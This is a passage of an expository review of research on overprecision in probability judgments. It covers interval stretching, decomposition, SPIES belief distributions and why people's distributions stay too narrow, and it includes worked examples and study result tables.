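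The Turin students also had a reason to be honest, because the student with the best score won 100 euros and the scoring rule took the whole distribution into account. This is some evidence against the idea that people give narrow ranges only to be informative. However, the test is imperfect because a single prize for the top score can also tempt people to gamble on a narrow range.

To fill in the distribution, half of the students gave values for fixed probabilities, as in the fractile questions, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed values. Earlier studies had found much better calibration with fixed values, but here the advantage was slight. Ferretti and colleagues think this is because the fixed values came from the students' own ranges, which were already too narrow. They suggest giving people the outer limits instead, but warn that people might treat those limits as information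 about the answer.

Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) followed this up with two experiments on general knowledge in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*. Bets and explanations again did little to reduce overprecision. Automatic stretching worked better, especially when judges gave probabilities for fixed values. Stretching uses a multiplier to widen a judge's initial range, and she then gives her distribution again over the new range. For example, a range of 100 to 200 might become 50 to 250, and she would then say how likely the truth is to be below 75, below 100 and so on.

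This differs from multiplying everyone's intervals by a factor such as 2.44. The judge decides how much probability, if any, to put in the added regions, so the multiplier doesn't have to be exactly right. But it is hard to tell whether she has recognised a possibility she had overlooked or has taken the wider range as a hint from the experimenter.

### Breaking the quantity into parts

Jain, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) split up the time horizon of a forecast. As Park and Budescu describe it, MBA students gave 90% intervals for three financial indicators. One group forecast them three months ahead. The other forecast them one month ahead, then two, then three, and gave wider intervals on average. This is probably because uncertainty should grow with time, so someone who has already given a range for next month feels obliged to widen it for later months. If monthly changes are independent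 and equally variable, a three-month range should be about 1.7 times as wide as a one-month range. Wider intervals are promising, but they don't show how often the truth fell inside.

Decomposition usually means estimating the parts of a quantity and combining them. Suppose a planner wants to estimate the cost of repairing a region's bridges. She guesses that 200 bridges need work at 50,000 dollars each, or 10 million dollars in total. For each of the two factors, her 90% interval runs from a third of her guess to three times it. Like many people's 90% intervals, hers contain the true value only half the time. Suppose also that her errors in the two factors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

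Independent errors partly cancel, so on a logarithmic scale the range for the product is √2 times as wide as the range for one factor. The correct combined range therefore extends by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, either way, from 2.1 million to 47 million dollars. But her true errors combine in the same way as her stated ones, so this range also contains the true value only 50% of the time. To contain it 90% of the time, the range would have to extend by a factor of about 44 either way.

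Many people would multiply the two low ends together and the two high ends together. This gives a factor of 9 either way, or 1.1 million to 90 million dollars, and a hit rate of about 66%. The improvement comes from a mistake, because the method assumes that both factors will be extreme in the same direction. With six such factors, the same mistake would, by coincidence, raise the hit rate to about 90%. If a planner's inputs were well calibrated, the range would be too wide, containing the true value 98% of the time with only two factors.

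If her errors are not independent, for instance because she tends to guess low on everything, an interval based on the seemingly correct factor of 4.7 contains the true value less than 50% of the time. In the extreme case, where her estimates of both parts are always off by the same proportion, it contains the true value only about 37% of the time. Decomposition can still improve the central guess when people know more about the parts than about the whole, but it does not by itself correct for intervals that were too narrow for the parts.

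## Does spreading probability over every outcome make people less overconfident?

With Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), people give a probability for each of a set of ranges (bins) that together cover every possible outcome. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and a computer works out an interval from the resulting belief distribution. People who give an interval directly don't have to say anything about the values outside it. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) introduced SPIES in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. They expected it to help because people tend to overlook extreme values unless something draws attention to them.

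### From probabilities to an interval

Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for a day's high temperature in degrees Fahrenheit:

| Bin | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 7% |

To find her 90% interval, the program starts with the most likely bin, 60–69, and adds neighbouring bins while the total stays at or below 90%. The 50–59 bin brings the total to 65%, and the 70–79 bin brings it to 85%. Either of the remaining bins would take it past 90%, so the program uses only part of the more likely one, 40–49. The total is 5 points short and that bin holds 8, so the program takes the upper five-eighths of it, or 6.25 degrees. Her interval runs from 43.75 to 80.

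This leaves 3% of her probability below the interval and 7% above it, so the ends are not her 5th and 95th percentiles, which would be about 46 and 83. Haran and colleagues call their rule conservative because it builds the interval from as few bins as possible. The rule assumes probability is spread evenly within each bin, and it needs an invented width for open-ended bins such as "110 or above". One advantage is that the same answers give an interval at any confidence level. Her 50% interval, for example, is 56 to 70.

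### The 2010 experiments

| People | What they estimated | SPIES hit rate | Ordinary 90% interval hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents | High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 88% | 74% |
| 116 online workers | High temperature in Washington a month ahead | 74% | 29% |
| 334 people in a laboratory | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 77% | 54% |

SPIES had the higher hit rate each time, but it reached about 90% only in the first experiment. The midpoints of the intervals were no closer to the truth with SPIES, so the method did not improve people's central guesses. The SPIES intervals were wider, at 32 degrees against 24 in the first experiment and 36 years against 18 in the third.

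In the first experiment, people also gave their 5th and 95th fractiles separately. The intervals between these fractiles contained the correct answer only 74% of the time, although they were 33 degrees wide on average. Eight people with very extreme answers account for much of that average, so the comparison doesn't show that SPIES intervals contain the correct answer more often at the same width.

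The two weather experiments are weaker evidence than their hit rates suggest. Everyone in each experiment predicted the temperature in one city over a few days, and the actual temperature was near the middle of the scale. In Washington the actual highs were between 31 and 40 degrees, and both scales were centred on about 35. Someone who knew nothing about Washington's weather could have scored a hit by spreading her probability around the middle bins.

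Haran and colleagues designed the third experiment to deal with this. The election years were spread across the twentieth century, and people giving ordinary intervals also had to stay between 1900 and 1999. SPIES intervals still contained the correct year 77% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary intervals. If errors were normally distributed, though, doubling the width of the ordinary intervals should have raised their hit rate to about 86%. Some of the extra width in the SPIES intervals may have been in the wrong places, or people may have made more very large errors than a normal distribution predicts.

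The layout of the bins also affected the answers. In the second experiment, people saw either ten or twenty main bins, over a range of either 100 or 200 degrees. With 10-degree bins, doubling the range made no difference to the average interval (33.4 against 33.5 degrees), but making the bins finer did change it. People with ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average. People with twenty bins, each half as wide, would have needed about 8.5 to cover the same range, but they used only 6.4. The design of the bins therefore partly determines the interval's width, which is awkward if the interval is supposed to show what the judge believes.

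Haran and colleagues did not report whether the extra hits were worth the extra width. The interval score probably improved, since the SPIES intervals were, if anything, still too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, on questions whose answers were powers of ten. The model's stated 90% intervals contained the truth 63% of the time. The researchers also built intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, and these contained the truth 85% of the time but had a worse average interval score, at 33.3 against 27.9. At the 99% level, where misses are penalized far more heavily, the intervals built from probabilities scored better than the stated ones.

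### Are people less sure afterwards?

Hu and Simmons (2023) argue in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that a wide SPIES interval might not mean the judge has become less certain. A judge shown ten bins may feel that she ought to put some probability in most of them, including some she considers impossible. Even a few such people would widen the average interval. To avoid this problem, Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered studies in which everyone made a prediction, some people also gave a belief distribution, and everyone then answered the same questions about how sure they were of the prediction. They expected to confirm that belief distributions reduce overconfidence.

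In their first study, 511 people predicted the winners of four American football games. Half then gave a belief distribution for the winning margin, and half gave an ordinary 90% interval. The intervals computed from the distributions were 39 points wide, compared with 19 for the ordinary intervals. Yet both groups gave their chosen teams about a 69% chance of winning, and they were right about 60% of the time.

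The other nine studies included a control group that gave only a best guess. The table shows the average chance people gave of their guess being close enough to the truth, with and without a belief distribution. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The figures for Studies 3, 4 and 5 are averages over two versions of the task.

| Study | What counted as right | Stated chance, no distribution | Stated chance, with distribution | Actually right, with distribution |
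|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Football score within 5 points | 59% | 63%* | 36% |
| 3 | Share of people with some preference, within 5 percentage points | 47% | 52%* | 23% |
| 4 | The same, or exactly right for 10 people | 54% | 53% | 17% |
| 5 | As in Study 3 | 62% | 66%* | 44% |
| 6 | Football score within 3 points | 49% | 51% | 27% |
| 7 | As in Study 3 | 47% | 50% | 26% |
| 8 | As in Study 3 | 50% | 52% | 19% |
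| 9 | Basketball score within 5 points | 57% | 62%* | 35% |
| 10 | Basketball score within 5 points | 56% | 61%* | 42% |

Belief distributions never significantly lowered confidence in these studies, and they usually raised it a little. People also rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and those ratings rose significantly in seven of the nine studies. Accuracy did not improve to match. The results were the same whether people gave the distribution before or after their best guess, so they were not just defending a number they had already given.

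The increase in confidence is small. It was largest on the first prediction and mostly shrank over the next three, so someone who makes dozens of estimates might hardly notice it. In a supplement to the paper, Hu and Simmons describe another study in which rated confidence fell slightly, although the chances people stated and the amounts they bet did not change significantly. They suspect that its questions confused people. They also asked 186 people in one study and 369 in another how sure they were before and after giving a distribution. More than 60% gave the same answer twice, and among the rest about as many became more confident as less. Perhaps people wanted to be consistent with their earlier answer. It is safer to conclude that belief distributions don't reliably reduce confidence than to conclude that they increase it.

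### Why confidence might rise

Hu and Simmons tried several other ways of getting people to think about alternatives. Asking for a second-best and third-best guess raised confidence ratings. Asking people to tick every bin that might contain the answer, without giving probabilities, lowered the ratings slightly in Study 8 and had no effect in Studies 9 and 10. But when people ticked the possible bins and then gave probabilities, they rated their chance of being right about 5 points higher than the control group did. So this increase seems to come from assigning the probabilities rather than from merely looking at all the outcomes.

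Hu and Simmons's proposed explanation is that people put most of their probability close to their best guess and then take the result as confirmation. In Study 9, people put an average of 83% of the probability in the three bins nearest their guess. Those who put more there were also more confident, but this is weak support, because people who were confident from the start would also put more there. People's written comments are slightly more direct evidence. Those who became surer commonly said that the exercise had made their guess look right or the alternatives implausible. Those who became less sure often said that they had noticed possibilities they hadn't thought of.

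The ticking task also gave some support to the original objection. In Studies 9 and 10, 62% and 65% of people later gave probability to bins they had not ticked as possible. Hu and Simmons interpret this as a sign that people feel obliged to fill the bins. It could also mean that people ticked only the plausible bins and then, on reflection, gave the others a small chance, which is what SPIES is meant to achieve. But they were more confident in their guess than the control group, which is harder to explain this way.

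### How both results can be true

A 90% interval depends mainly on the probability a person gives to outcomes far from her guess. Her chance of being within 5 points depends on the probability close to it. She can raise both at once by taking probability from the outcomes in between, and then her 90% interval gets wider while her confidence in the guess goes up. Hu and Simmons measured confidence near the guess. Their results therefore don't show that SPIES intervals are worse than ordinary ones, and in four of the six studies where they could compare widths, the SPIES intervals were wider. (In Study 2 there was no difference and in Study 6 they were narrower, possibly because the bins covered a limited range of scores.)

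The figures in the supplement also show that people's distributions imply less confidence than the answers they give straight afterwards. In Study 9, the bins were 10 points wide, so the bin containing a person's best guess was about as wide as the range within 5 points of that guess. People gave that bin 47% on average, then put their chance of being within 5 points at 62%. They were right 35% of the time. In Study 10, the corresponding figures were 43%, 61% and 42%. A bin only roughly matches a 5-point margin, but people look considerably less overconfident in their distributions than in their direct answers.

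If so, SPIES may be more useful to someone collecting estimates than to the person making them. A planner can compute a better interval from an engineer's belief distribution, but an engineer who fills in the bins and then makes the decision herself may act with as much confidence as before, or more.

Hu and Simmons studied only online participants with no special expertise, who predicted sports scores and other people's preferences. They suggest that belief distributions might lower confidence on subjects where people naturally spread their probability more widely. Moore, who co-invented SPIES, gave them feedback on the paper. He still uses belief distributions to measure certainty, and they are the key measure in his design for *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026).

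### Do later ordinary intervals improve?

Haran and colleagues used the experiment on presidents to check whether SPIES also widens the ordinary intervals people give afterwards. Half the participants gave ordinary intervals for eight presidents and then used SPIES for the other eight, and half did the reverse. Ordinary intervals averaged 15.6 years when they came first and 20.8 years after SPIES. By contrast, Haran and colleagues report that people who had used the adaptive procedure of Winman and colleagues went back to their usual narrow ranges.

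The improvement was real but modest. In the normal case, ordinary intervals would have needed to be about 40 years wide to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, so the carryover closed roughly a fifth of the gap. The improvement also appeared within a single session, and nobody retested the participants later.

Hu and Simmons doubt that SPIES caused the wider intervals. These always came in the second half of the quiz, and people may have realised by then how little they knew about presidents. Haran and colleagues had looked for such a trend and found that the last interval in each set of eight was no wider than the first. A steady drift large enough to explain the whole difference would have added about 4.5 years over eight questions, so their check is some evidence against one. It can't rule out a sudden change when the format switched. For example, people who had just worked with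 decades might have started to think in rounder numbers.

To test for carryover without this problem, Hu and Simmons had 1,915 people guess how many others shared certain preferences. Half gave a belief distribution after each guess, and everyone then gave an ordinary 90% interval for the same question. The intervals were 29.3 percentage points wide after a distribution and 29.5 without one. The distributions implied intervals of 39.7 points, about 10 points wider than the ones the same people then wrote down.

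The newer study did not exactly repeat the 2010 experiment, in which people practised on eight presidents and then gave intervals for different ones. But everyone in the newer study answered four questions, so the later intervals followed some practice on other items. The newer study was also much larger. And if working through all the bins changes how people think about a quantity, the effect should be easiest to see on that same quantity.

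### Why belief distributions are still too narrow

People put too much probability in too few bins even when they can see every outcome. Soll and colleagues set out to explain this with the experiment on commuting times and similar quantities, in which they also measured how concentrated the real populations were. To work out how much concentration each person's knowledge justified, they ranked the bins from most to least likely according to that person, then counted how much of the real population fell into the top bin, the top two bins and so on.

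On their scale, where 1 means everything in one bin, people's distributions averaged 0.435 and the real populations 0.404, so people had a fairly good idea of how much commuting times or incomes vary. But their knowledge justified only 0.238, because they were often wrong about which bins were the common ones. Averaged over the top bin, the top two and so on, they overstated the probability by about 10 percentage points. (The preprint gives the group sizes inconsistently. Its dropout figures fit 284 people who knew the median and 310 who didn't, as in its table of results.)

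People leave out their own doubt about which outcome is most common. Suppose that 40% of a city's workers fall into the most common of five commuting categories and 15% into each of the others. Someone who knows these figures, but is only 60% sure which category is the most common, should give the one she picks a probability of 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15%, or 30%. If she answers 40%, she has used the correct share for the most common category but ignored the chance that she picked the wrong one.

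In another experiment, Soll and colleagues asked 960 people one of two questions. Half estimated the share of people in the most common category, "whichever category that happens to be". The other half picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. Someone who isn't certain which category is most common should give a lower answer to the second question than to the first.

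| Question | Average answer | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most common category | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of falling in the category you picked | 41.0% | 28.0% |

The answers were almost the same, although the correct figures were 13 points apart. Asking people how sure they were of their pick did not lower the average. Those who were "not at all confident" gave a probability 14 points below the estimated share in the most common category, which is the right direction. Those who were "extremely confident" gave one 15 points above it, which can't be right, because the category they picked can't hold more people than the most common one. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average their two kinds of uncertainty, although their own ignorance should only make the distribution wider. The published version, which reports four experiments instead of three, comes to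 the same overall conclusion.

SPIES was designed to solve a different problem. Showing people every bin can remind them of outcomes they had overlooked, but it doesn't tell them how much probability to move there in case their overall view is wrong. Even an obvious reminder that they could be wrong had little effect. In a further experiment with 672 people, the researchers told some of them the most common category for three questions, then announced that they would stop. This group's guesses about which bins were common got worse, but they didn't spread their probability any wider than people who kept getting the information.
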